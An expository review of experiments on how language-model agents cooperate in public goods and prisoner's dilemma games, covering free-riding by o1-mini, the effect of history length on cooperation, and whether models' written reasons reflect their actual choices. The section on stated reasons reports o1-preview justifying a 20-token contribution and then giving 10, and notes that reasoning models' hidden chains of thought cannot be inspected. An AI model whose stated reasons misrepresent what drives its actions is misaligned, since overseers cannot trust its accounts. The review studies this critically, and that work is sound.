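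Much of the difference between o1-mini's contributions and people's may come from which group they chose. Averaged over all rounds, people contributed 18.3 tokens in the sanctioning group and 2.9 in the group without sanctions. If o1-mini had made the same choices of group but contributed as much as people did in each, it would have averaged about 7.2 tokens, not far above its actual 5.4. The same calculation gives 10.2 for o1-preview, which actually averaged 9.2. The main question about these two models is therefore why they so often left the group in which cooperation could be enforced.

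### How a group can contribute more and earn less

At high effort, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens a round and earned 36.95. Agents that never contributed anything would have earned 40. The payoff rules explain how this is possible. Each contributed token raises the group's total by 0.6, and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment token destroys 4 (1 from the punisher and 3 from the punished). Averaged over the seven agents, this gives:

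payoff per round = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × punishment tokens assigned

The o3-mini agents contributed 12.57 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 47.5. They earned 10.6 less, which corresponds to roughly 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round, or nearly 4 in the rounds an agent spent in the sanctioning group. Agents contributed at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases and at most 5 in 30%, so high contributors had many free-riders to punish.

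People in the sanctioning group also earned less than 40 at first, but their punishment led to higher contributions and then became mostly unnecessary. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly reports that adding a punishment stage raised people's contributions but not those of the agents tested.

The formula also explains why GPT-4o earned more than Llama-3.3-70B while contributing 5 fewer tokens. GPT-4o agents almost never punished, whereas Llama's payoff implies about one punishment token per agent per round. Unlike people, all the models used more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence, and wonder whether cooperation sustained by rewards would last. Cooperation decayed in Gürerk's reward-only groups, which gives some reason for that worry, but the agents that relied most on rewards showed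 no such decay over 15 rounds.

### Why o1-mini stopped contributing

One o1-mini agent first joined the sanctioning group, which it said would let it encourage higher contributions. It contributed 10 tokens and finished the round with about −10.7 tokens. Without sanctions it would have earned more than 30, so the sanctions it gave and received reduced its payoff by over 40 tokens. In the second round it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing.

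The agent reasoned that it should contribute zero because nothing in this group enforced cooperation and the others, who had been contributing about 10 tokens, were unlikely to contribute more without sanctions. It concluded that contributing would only lose it tokens, and that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

For a single round, the conclusion follows from the payoffs alone, as long as the group has at least two members. In a repeated game, it depends on the second step, where the agent considered whether contributing would lead others to give more, but not whether free-riding would lead them to give less. If some of them were conditional cooperators, free-riding would also reduce their later contributions.

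By the tenth round, the agent could correctly point out that others in the group had been contributing little or nothing. Its reasoning was probably part of the cause, because the other players were copies of the same model, and any that reasoned the same way would have stopped contributing too. The agent's history also contained its own earlier justifications, which may have made it more likely to repeat them.

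The agent had even less basis for its choice of group. In the sixth round, it still cited its one bad experience in the sanctioning group as a reason to stay away. It avoided that group because it had been punished there, a reason that is not part of the dominance argument. People who free-rode in the sanctioning group's first round also did badly, earning 30.2 tokens on average, yet nearly everyone ended up in that group.

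### Counting the reasons

To compare reasons across thousands of decisions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each written justification into 15 categories, with several allowed at once. The categories belong to four families: economic reasoning, social cooperation, risk management, and control and strategy. They then compared how often each reason appeared among models with different patterns over time. Some of the largest differences between the cooperative models and o1-mini, the only declining one, are these:

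| Stated reason | Decision | Cooperative models | o1-mini | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | Contribution | 91.5% | 28.1% | 63.4 |
| Nash equilibrium or rational self-interest | Contribution | 3.6% | 35.9% | 32.3 |
| Free-riding on others | Contribution | 0.1% | 28.3% | 28.2 |
| Encouraging cooperation | Group choice | 83.1% | 28.7% | 54.4 |
| Control over the game or other players | Group choice | 68.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
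| Avoiding risk | Group choice | 5.8% | 36.7% | 30.9 |
| Avoiding complexity | Group choice | 0.4% | 27.3% | 26.9 |

The paper concludes from these differences that cooperation depends on "pro-social" ways of thinking and that free-riding comes from self-interested calculation. But its counts fit at least as well with the view that both kinds of model reason about payoffs. Economic reasons appeared in 86.4% of the cooperative models' justifications for their contributions and 92.0% of o1-mini's, and the confidence intervals overlap. When choosing a group, both cited higher payoffs about 94% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B contributed everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token it contributed returned only 0.23 directly, so contributing everything could maximize its own payoff only if doing so earned it rewards or led others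 to give more.

Both kinds of model usually wrote as if they wanted higher payoffs, but their reasoning differed on whether the other players would respond. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification method to newer models, with a Gemini model in place of GPT-4o, and found something similar. Individual payoff was an important reason in every model and scenario, including those in which agents cooperated, while concern for everyone's total payoff was mostly absent.

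The differences in the table may partly reflect o1-mini's writing style, since it was the only declining model. The label "free-riding" describes the action almost as much as a reason for it, so an agent that contributes nothing is almost certain to receive that label. GPT-4o, which classified the justifications, was also one of the cooperative players. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues validated its labels by hand, but an outside judge would have been more independent.

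### Whether the stated reasons were the causes

Even perfect labels would describe only what the agents wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that influenced the decision and correctly describes how they relate. A convincing justification can fail this test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the written reasoning may fully support an answer that the model produced directly from the prompt.

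The problem is worse for OpenAI's reasoning models, which are of most interest here. Llama and GPT-4o wrote their reasons before stating a choice, so the text could affect what they chose. The reasoning models first produced a long chain of thought, which OpenAI does not release, and then wrote the short justification that GPT-4o classified. The comparison is therefore between the reasoning of Llama and GPT-4o and a summary from the reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, but that test examined their chains of thought, which nobody outside OpenAI could read in this case.

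At least once, a model's choice contradicted its stated reason. In the last round, o1-preview justified contributing 20 tokens and then contributed 10. Under *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithful reasoning, this would count as a failure of consistency between reasoning and answer.

Experiments on a model whose internal activations can be inspected give a better idea of how much its written reasoning explains. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programmed opponents. They stopped the chain of thought after each sentence and measured which opponent the model thought it faced and how likely the model was to defect. Its belief about the opponent tended to change before its planned action did, and the action usually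 settled only near the end, so the reasoning was not just added to a decision already made. But the written reasoning was incomplete, since the model's activations pointed to words such as "exploit" hundreds of tokens before the text mentioned exploitation, and to other concepts that the text mostly never mentioned.

One of their results bears on o1-mini's argument. The best reply to an opponent that copied the model's previous move was to cooperate, but the model's probability of cooperating fell from 71% before it reasoned to 35% afterwards. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this opponent for one that always defects. Reasoning reduced cooperation here because it led the model to believe, wrongly, that the other player would not respond to its moves. O1-mini's case for contributing nothing depended on the same belief. The parallel is only suggestive, because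 the game, the model and the opponents all differ.

### Changes to the payoffs and the wording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the contrast depended on the multiplier, the effect and cost of punishment, or the endowment by varying each of them. Llama-3.3-70B contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment in every version. Contributions from o1-mini varied more, from 7% to 50%, but were always far below Llama's. This is good evidence that the gap between these two models did not come from one arbitrary choice of payoffs.

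The checks give less support to the idea that o1-mini was calculating its best reply. With a multiplier of 2.5, full cooperation pays 70 tokens a round instead of 52, and each member of a group of two profits from contributing. But o1-mini contributed an average of 1.4 tokens, less than the 4.0 it contributed with a multiplier of 1.2. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that o1-mini contributed more when the incentive was stronger.

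The checks also do little to test the wider claim about reasoning models, because they cover only one model of each kind. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and no model in the experiment played both with and without reasoning. The results for the two unstable models still come from one run each, so the swings in a single group of seven may reflect chance differences in how that run started as much as the model itself.

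In a final check, a new prompt described the game as a community project and called the groups "Independent" and "Accountable". Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, a larger change than would be expected from the paper's emphasis on stable behaviour. The new prompt also instructed agents to think about the best approach for themselves and potentially for the community, so the new description alone may not explain the drop.

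It also made agents state their choice before their reasons, a change that bears on whether the reasons cause the choices. Llama-3.3-70B does no hidden reasoning, so the reasons it wrote in a given round could not affect that round's contribution. It still contributed 94% of its endowment, the same as before. Its reasons from earlier rounds remained in its history and may have influenced later choices, but Llama evidently did not need to write out reasons before each decision in order to cooperate.

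## Five hundred rounds: how remembered defections build up

Li and Shirado's agents saw every earlier round of a ten-round game, and those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw the five most recent rounds. Neither experiment varied the length of this history, so neither could show how much it affects an agent's choices. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied it from 0 to 80 rounds in games of up to 500 rounds, using seven open-weight models. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, but no other experiment in this field has followed agents for so long.

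In the public goods game, three copies of the same model receive 1 point each per round and either contribute it or keep it. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so m = 0.5. Each player earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own long-run total payoff. It also says that another round will follow with 99% probability, and that the agent's choice will be visible to others and may influence them. The agents write out their reasoning before they choose.

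By the condition derived earlier, full contribution is an equilibrium in this game when the continuation probability is at least 0.5, a threshold far below 0.99. A selfish agent therefore has a strong reason to contribute if it expects the others to respond to its choices, and the payoffs don't force a group into free-riding.

### Contributions at each history length

Liu and colleagues ran each combination of model and history length three times. The table gives the percentage of choices that were contributions, averaged over whole runs.

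| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With no history, nobody can react to anyone else's choices, so free-riding is the best a selfish agent can do. Six of the seven models mostly free-rode, even though the prompt still told them their choices would be visible.

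With two rounds of history, contributions rose a lot in every model except Mistral-7B, where they rose only a little. As the history grew longer, contributions fell in five models but stayed near 100% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Every agent was told to maximise its own long-run payoff, so that goal alone can't explain why one model contributed 4% of the time and another 100%.

The two models that ended near zero, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are also the only reasoning models of the seven. That fits the earlier experiments, but both come from OpenAI, so they are little more than one case. GPT-OSS-120B also does not free-ride in every game. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 100% of the time at every history length except zero, even though cooperation there also requires a continuation probability of 0.5. One relevant difference may be that the public goods game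 has a third player. An agent that withholds its point to punish one free-rider also hurts the groupmate who contributed, and that groupmate may retaliate.

The number of past rounds a model sees can change what an experimenter concludes about it. GPT-OSS-120B contributed 77% of the time when it saw three past rounds and 23% when it saw ten.

### Did contributions fall during a run?

The table compares different sets of runs, so it does not show that contributions at a history length of 80 started high and then declined. Liu and colleagues do not report contributions round by round, but their appendix gives average payoffs calculated in two ways, once with all rounds weighted equally and once with each round weighted 1% less than the one before. A group's average payoff in this game is 1 + 0.5 × the share of points contributed, so both figures can be converted into contribution rates.

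For Llama-4-Scout with 80 rounds of history, the plain average is 1.23, or 46% contributed, and the average weighted toward early rounds is 1.32, or 64%. If contributions were constant up to round 100 and constant again afterwards, they would be about 80% in the first period and just under 40% in the second. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B, with averages of 1.02 and 1.05, gives roughly 15% and 1%. These are rough estimates, but the early-weighted average is higher for all five models whose contributions fell with history length. With two rounds of history, the two averages don't differ consistently. Long histories therefore probably caused contributions to decline within each run, and in GPT-OSS-120B most of the decline happened well before round 100.

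With 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B agents lost almost all the benefit of cooperation. Full cooperation can gain a player 0.5 points per round, but these agents gained only 0.02, compared with 0.38 when they had two rounds of history.

### From a stray defection to a settled pattern

According to Liu and colleagues, the decline begins because a model's answers are partly random, so even in a group that usually contributes, an agent will sometimes keep its point. Another agent reads this in the history and keeps its own point in response. With a history length of 2, both defections disappear from the prompt within a few rounds and the group can go back to cooperating. With a length of 80, the agents go on reading them for 80 rounds, together with any retaliation that followed. In their reasoning, the agents list the past defections and write less about what future cooperation would earn,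 which makes further defections more likely, until the history contains little except defection.

The length of the history matters even if agents slip very rarely. Suppose, for example, that each of three agents accidentally keeps its point 1% of the time. A two-round history contains six choices and has no defections 94% of the time. An 80-round history contains 240 choices and has none only 9% of the time. The expected share of defections is the same in both, so the extra length wouldn't affect an agent that judged its groupmates by their average, but an agent that reacts to any defection it can see would almost always find one in the longer history.

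In an early test, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after the other player had defected just once (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023).

The reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B wrote in the public goods game shows how a group can get stuck free-riding. With two rounds of history, its reasoning in the opening rounds was that contributing could encourage others and raise everyone's long-term payoff. With 20 rounds, it decided in round 48 to keep its point unless both other agents contributed together. If all three agents adopt that rule, none will ever contribute first. With 80 rounds, its reasoning in round 500 was just a copy of the previous round's result, in which all three had kept their points. By then free-riding was also the best reply, unless an agent could persuade the others to follow its example.

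The explanation fits some models better than others. Llama-4-Scout's three runs were almost identical with two rounds of history (a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points) but varied widely with 80 (24 points), as one would expect if early accidents determine later play. GPT-OSS-20B fits less well, because it kept its point more than half the time even with two rounds of history. Defection was already common, and a longer history simply included more of it.

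### Memory and cooperation in people

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a milder version of the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, 368 students played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 150 rounds. Each student was randomly paired with one of seven anonymous groupmates in every round. The screen showed what both players had done in up to four of their most recent meetings, with the number fixed for each session and set to zero in some. Because partners were anonymous, participants could not supplement this history from their own memory.

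Cooperation began at about 50%. It fell to about 10% without any record, but eventually rose above 50% in every session with a record. It was highest, at about 60%, when people saw two past meetings, significantly higher than when they saw none or four.

Ma and colleagues found that people who saw only mutual cooperation in the record were less likely to defect when the record was longer. But a past defection reduced cooperation more than a past act of cooperation raised it, so a longer record containing both tended to reduce cooperation. Pairs whose record showed only defections were also less likely to resume cooperating if they saw two or more past meetings than if they saw one.

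Liu and colleagues present this as a human parallel, but the students who saw four meetings still cooperated more than half the time. The experiment didn't test longer records, and it used pairs rather than groups.

Evolutionary theory predicts the reverse. In a model first described in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), players of a repeated public goods game remember how often they and the others contributed over a set number of rounds. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) shows that longer memories make it easier for cooperation to evolve, especially in small groups, because they increase the number of ways to stabilise it. An agent that sees 80 rounds could also ignore 78 of them and play as if it saw two, so the harm came from how the models used the extra history.

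### Replacing the history with an invented one

A longer history adds defections to the prompt, but it also makes the prompt longer, and language models can become less reliable with long prompts. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. They used the Trust Game, a two-player game in which each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, with the ordinary two-round history for comparison.

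| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

The content of the history clearly matters. Prompt length can't explain the collapse, because all the agents in the first two columns saw 80 rounds. The invented rounds also did more than remove evidence of defection, since every model cooperated more with them than when it saw only the two latest rounds. A long run of cooperation seems to encourage more of it. The agents may have inferred that their partner was reliable or just continued the pattern in the text, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

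Far fewer than 80 real rounds were enough to undo the effect. When 40 real rounds followed 40 invented ones, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell to 11.6% and Gemma's to 10.6%.

A different experiment with edited histories found no recovery. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against a script that always defected. After 14 rounds, the program deleted the opponent's defections from the history. Cooperation fell from 26.9% to 21.9%, about the same drop as without any deletion. Monoli and colleagues infer that the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation and kept to it after the evidence for it was deleted. A simpler explanation is that the script kept defecting, so defecting was still the correct reply. In the Trust Game runs, the partner was another copy of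 the model whose history was also edited, so more cooperation by one could lead the other to cooperate more.

Stored memories can also mislead newer models in other settings. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) found that notes from harmless sessions led six frontier models to behave less safely or reliably in later tasks.

### Short and long memories in the same group

Liu and colleagues also mixed agents with history lengths of 2 and 80 in the public goods game. Agents in the same group play the same rounds and differ only in how many they can see. In groups of GPT-OSS-20B with one short-memory and two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time and the long-memory agents 5.0%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 48.8%.

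Long memories lowered the group's earnings but gave the agents that had them an advantage over the short-memory agent. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent earned about 0.86 points a round, less than the 1 point it could have had by never contributing, while each long-memory agent earned about 1.19. When all three agents had short memories, each earned about 1.24.

Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious, with a single long-memory agent making its groupmates contribute less. That fits GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups contributed 47% of the time without a long-memory agent, 28% with one and 16% with two. But Llama-4-Scout's groups contributed most, about 90% of the time, when they mixed short-memory and long-memory agents, compared with 83% when all the agents had short memories and 46% when all had long ones.

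Chance may account for some of these differences. GPT-OSS-20B groups with only long memories contributed 21% of the time in this comparison, with a standard deviation of 22 points, but 5% in the main experiment under what should be the same conditions.

### Counting words about the future

Liu and colleagues tested the part of their explanation that concerns reasoning by counting two kinds of terms in 378,000 reasoning texts from all four games. The first kind was forward-looking, such as "future", "signal" and "forgive". The second kind was terms they associated with caution or with following the past, such as "risk", "punish" and "pattern". With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50.4% of the counted terms in the ten combinations of model and game where cooperation had stayed at 95% or more, and 34.0% in the other 18 combinations.

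In a second count with broader word lists, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand as history length rose from 2 to 80, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 42.0 to 37.9. The frequency of defensive words such as "betray" and "defect" hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents with long histories lost sight of the benefits of cooperating rather than becoming more suspicious.

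The counts are weak evidence for that. Agents in a cooperative group will naturally write about cooperation, whatever made them cooperate. The word lists are also crude. "Optimal" counts as a cooperative word even when an agent describes free-riding as optimal. "Consistently" counts as following the past even when an agent notes that everyone has consistently contributed. And because the history labels free-riding "A1", an agent can mention many defections without using any word from the defensive list.

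### Training a model to look ahead

To find out whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning. The examples came from other models' play in the public goods game, and a judge model had rated each one as strongly forward-looking. With 80 rounds of history, contributions rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in games outside the training data, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma.

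Liu and colleagues filtered the reasoning texts for forward-looking style, not for the action, but 98% of the texts that passed ended in a contribution. The model therefore had almost no examples of looking ahead and then keeping the point, and it could have learned the action as easily as the reasoning. The transfer to the other two games does little to show which it learned, because all three games use the label "A0" for the cooperative choice.

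The Traveler's Dilemma is a better test. Two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, 2 points then move from the higher claimant to the lower one. The most cooperative choice, a claim of 5, is labeled "A3", and the least cooperative is labeled "A0", so a model that had merely learned to answer "A0" would never have cooperated. The fine-tuned model cooperated 95.9% of the time with 80 rounds of history, up from 16.6%. With some shorter histories, however, between 12% and 25% of its runs collapsed into low claims.

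The training therefore taught the model more than a label. It may still have taught the model only to pick whichever option is best for the group, with the forward-looking language having no effect on that choice. Training on equally forward-looking texts that end in free-riding, or on cooperative texts that never mention the future, would help to test this. It is also unclear how the fine-tuned model treats free-riders. It played only against copies of itself and almost always contributed, at every history length, so it may have stopped responding to other players altogether.

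### Removing the written reasoning

Finally, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only their choice, without any explanation. In the most striking result, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. That result comes from the Trust Game. For each model, Liu and colleagues picked out the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. In the public goods game, the same model contributed 100% of the time with or without reasoning. The table gives the contribution rates for all seven models in that game, again with 80 rounds of history.

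| Model | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Removing the reasoning raised contributions by only about 5 points on average across the models. It raised Mistral-7B's contributions as much as the fine-tuning did, so the original model could already cooperate fully when given a long history if it answered without writing anything first. Gemma, however, stopped contributing altogether without the reasoning. Reasoning steps reduced GPT-4o's contributions in one-shot games, but in this repeated game their effect depends on the model.

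The results without reasoning also look odd at history length 3. Gemma contributed 79% of the time at that length and never at any other. Mistral-7B contributed 75% of the time, compared with 100% at the lengths just before and after. Both figures are close to the 71% that each model contributed at length 3 with reasoning, so the agents may have received a different prompt in those runs.

The instruction probably did not stop GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from reasoning, because both are reasoning models and a prompt that forbids explanations in the answer does not switch off their chain of thought. Their contributions fell steeply with history length under both prompts. When GPT-OSS-120B gave no explanation, its contributions fell from 79.6% to 9.0%. The comparison is therefore least informative for these two models, which free-rode the most.

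## Models whose contributions do not fall over the rounds

In two experiments from 2026, most open-weight models contributed at least as much at the end as at the start. Both experiments used the version of the game economists know best, with four players, ten rounds and m = 0.4. In *The Memory Curse*, by contrast, contributions probably fell within a run when agents could see 80 past rounds.

### Ten rounds with six sizes of Qwen 2.5

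Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size came in two versions, with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Teo ran these 12 models with five sampling temperatures (which set how random the answers are), two levels of numerical precision and three prompt wordings, for a total of 360 combinations.

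Each combination was run in 24 groups of four, to match an earlier experiment with 96 people in St. Gallen. Players received 20 tokens each round, stayed in the same group and saw what each groupmate had contributed. The instruction-tuned models were prompted to answer with only a number.

| Player | Average change per round (tokens) | Last-round contribution, instruction-tuned model with neutral prompt |
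|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | +0.24 | 9.8 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.13 | 13.0 |
| 3 billion | +0.19 | 11.5 |
| 7 billion | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| 14 billion | +0.16 | 12.5 |
| 32 billion | +0.15 | 8.0 |
| People in St. Gallen | −0.91 | – |

Over a whole game, people's contributions fell by about 8 tokens, while the models' rose by 1 or 2. Contributions declined in only a few of the 360 combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive prompt, and even the steepest decline was slower than people's. The groups of models therefore kept much of the gain from cooperation. In the last round, the 7-billion-parameter agents earned about 29 tokens on average and the 32-billion-parameter agents about 25. An agent earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

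Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar pattern in other model families. Of 11 open-weight models, seven contributed more in round ten than in round one, three contributed the same amount, and one, Qwen3-32B, fell from 15% of the endowment to zero. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 55% to 97%, and Qwen3-14B contributed half in both rounds. Most of the models started close to the human average of about half the endowment, so they differed from people mainly in later rounds.

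### Responding to others without declining

People's contributions fall partly because people match only part of what their groupmates contribute. Teo tested whether the models match others at all, using a version of the Zurich table in which the prompt gave each of the other three players' contributions, from 0 to 20 tokens, and the model had to state its own.

Larger models responded more strongly to what the others contributed. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on temperature, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34 and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. Teo puts the figure for human conditional cooperators at 0.5 to 0.7, and the average over all participants in Zurich was 0.425. The 32-billion model responds about as strongly as people do, yet its contributions don't decline over the rounds. Teo infers that the model can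 respond to others but doesn't revise its expectations of them from round to round.

The slope alone can't show this. Suppose a player contributes a tokens when the others contribute nothing, and b more for each token they contribute on average. If everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions settle at:

a/(1 − b)

In Zurich, where a was about 1, this gives the 1.7 tokens mentioned earlier. At a temperature of 0.7, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slope of 0.57. If it gave 3.4 tokens when the others gave nothing, its groups would settle at about 8 tokens, roughly where they finished. A model could thus update fully after every round and still show no decline. Teo does not report a, which would help decide between these explanations. Teo also wrote a prompt that asks agents to predict their groupmates' next contributions, but reports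 no results from it.

Group composition may also matter. All four agents were copies of one model with the same settings, whereas human groups often include people who contribute nothing from the start and lead the others to contribute less. Under the same payoffs, contributions by Bin Tareaf's simulated conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much like those of the simulated players in the Zurich study.

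### An uncertain end and an announced last round

Teo's other test changed what the agents knew about the end of the game. One prompt announced ten rounds, and another gave no fixed end but stated an 80% chance of another round each time, well above the 50% at which full contribution becomes an equilibrium in this game. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more with the uncertain end, depending on temperature. A longer expected game does not explain the increase, because a game with an 80% chance of continuing lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the announced ten. Smaller models and all the versions without instruction tuning contributed about the same under both prompts.

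If the 32-billion-parameter model gave more because contributing could influence later rounds, it might give less in the final round. To test this, Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the ten-round prompt. The model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The test is weaker because the published example of this prompt shows only two past rounds of a ten-round game before the added sentence. If the agents received the same combination, they had conflicting information about which round they were in.

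### Recalling an answer or computing one

Teo concludes that the model recalls a response suited to the type of game and keeps to it, without working out what its position in the game implies. The "level-k" in the title comes from a theory that ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-0 player doesn't reason about other players, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. In Teo's account, a model's size sets its level, which stays fixed throughout the game.

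The same contributions could also come from correct backward induction. A player might like to contribute something for its own sake and otherwise want to earn as much as possible. In a ten-round game, this player works out that contributing can't secure later cooperation, so in every round it gives only what it likes to give. When the end is uncertain, contributing can increase its later earnings, so it gives more. Teo observed these same choices. It seems unlikely that a 32-billion-parameter model did this reasoning before producing a single number, but the contributions don't rule it out.

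The required format is a more serious problem for Teo's account. A model that must answer immediately has little opportunity to compute anything, so these results can't show what it would do if it could write out its reasoning. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) illustrates the difference in matching pennies, where one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they don't. Two of three models showed no significant response to changes in their own prize when they answered immediately. The third, Gemma 4, was also tested with reasoning. On 65 of the 72 prompts where the payoffs favoured one action, it then chose that action in all 40 replies.

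*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in the public goods game, comparing 21 versions of small open-weight models from seven families. In a test where the models had to choose without explaining themselves, they contributed 73.7% of the time when told that the round was the last and 73.2% when told that another would follow with 99% probability, which agrees with Teo's result. In a separate test that asked for a rationale first, average contributions were between 6 and 17 percentage points lower in the last round. The models varied widely and the two tests used different payoffs and histories, so this is only weak evidence that writing out reasons makes the last round affect contributions more.

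A better way to detect recall is to change a familiar game so that the textbook answer is no longer the best one. Bin Tareaf did this with several games, though not with the public goods game. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earned the individual player more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. It seems to have recalled that players defect at the end, without accounting for the changed payoffs.

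In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, which made offers below 40 worth rejecting. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30, close to the usual human cutoff, but accepted 33 and 37. Only one of the 12 models, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used the right cutoff. It was also the only one trained to reason.

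These results support Teo's idea that models without written reasoning often rely on remembered patterns. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) provides further support. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%, apparently because the models copied the form of the examples. However, training on small games made models much more likely to solve larger games they had never seen, so the limitation isn't permanent.

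Recall is still hard to distinguish from calculation using answers alone. Teo also had the models play a game in which each player guesses a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every temperature. A constant answer suggests recall, but 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model could have reached it by a short calculation.

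### Size, instruction tuning and temperature

Instruction tuning had the largest effect on opening contributions in Teo's experiment. The regression estimate is that tuned models contributed about 5 tokens more in the first round than untuned ones. Teo suggests that tuning makes models more cooperative, but some of the gap may come from the prompts, which also differed. Untuned models only continue text, so their prompts ended mid-sentence, just before the amount that the participant "places".

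*Coopshift* used the same procedure for tuned and untuned models and found no consistent effect of tuning over 200 rounds. With m = 0.4 and 40 visible past rounds, the most fully tuned version contributed more than the untuned one in four families and less in three. In those three families, the untuned models contributed at least 98% of the time at every marginal return tested, so they may hardly have responded to the payoffs.

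Model size had a smaller effect. Larger Qwen 2.5 models started at about the same level as smaller ones, but their contributions settled lower in the second half of the game, with an average drop of about 2 tokens from the smallest model to the largest. The last-round figures in the table show large exceptions to this trend.

The pattern also depends on the experiment. In Bin Tareaf's version of the game, the two smallest Qwen3 models contributed their whole endowment in the last round, the second largest contributed half, and the largest contributed nothing. But Qwen2.5-14B contributed more than Qwen2.5-7B (79% against 48%), whereas Teo found the reverse (62% against 78%). The payoffs were the same, so the two results probably differ because of the prompts or how the models were run.

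Higher temperatures spread out the opening contributions and weakened the upward trend. Numerical precision made no measurable difference on average. No combination of settings reproduced the variety of human choices, because copies of one model tend to cluster around one amount.

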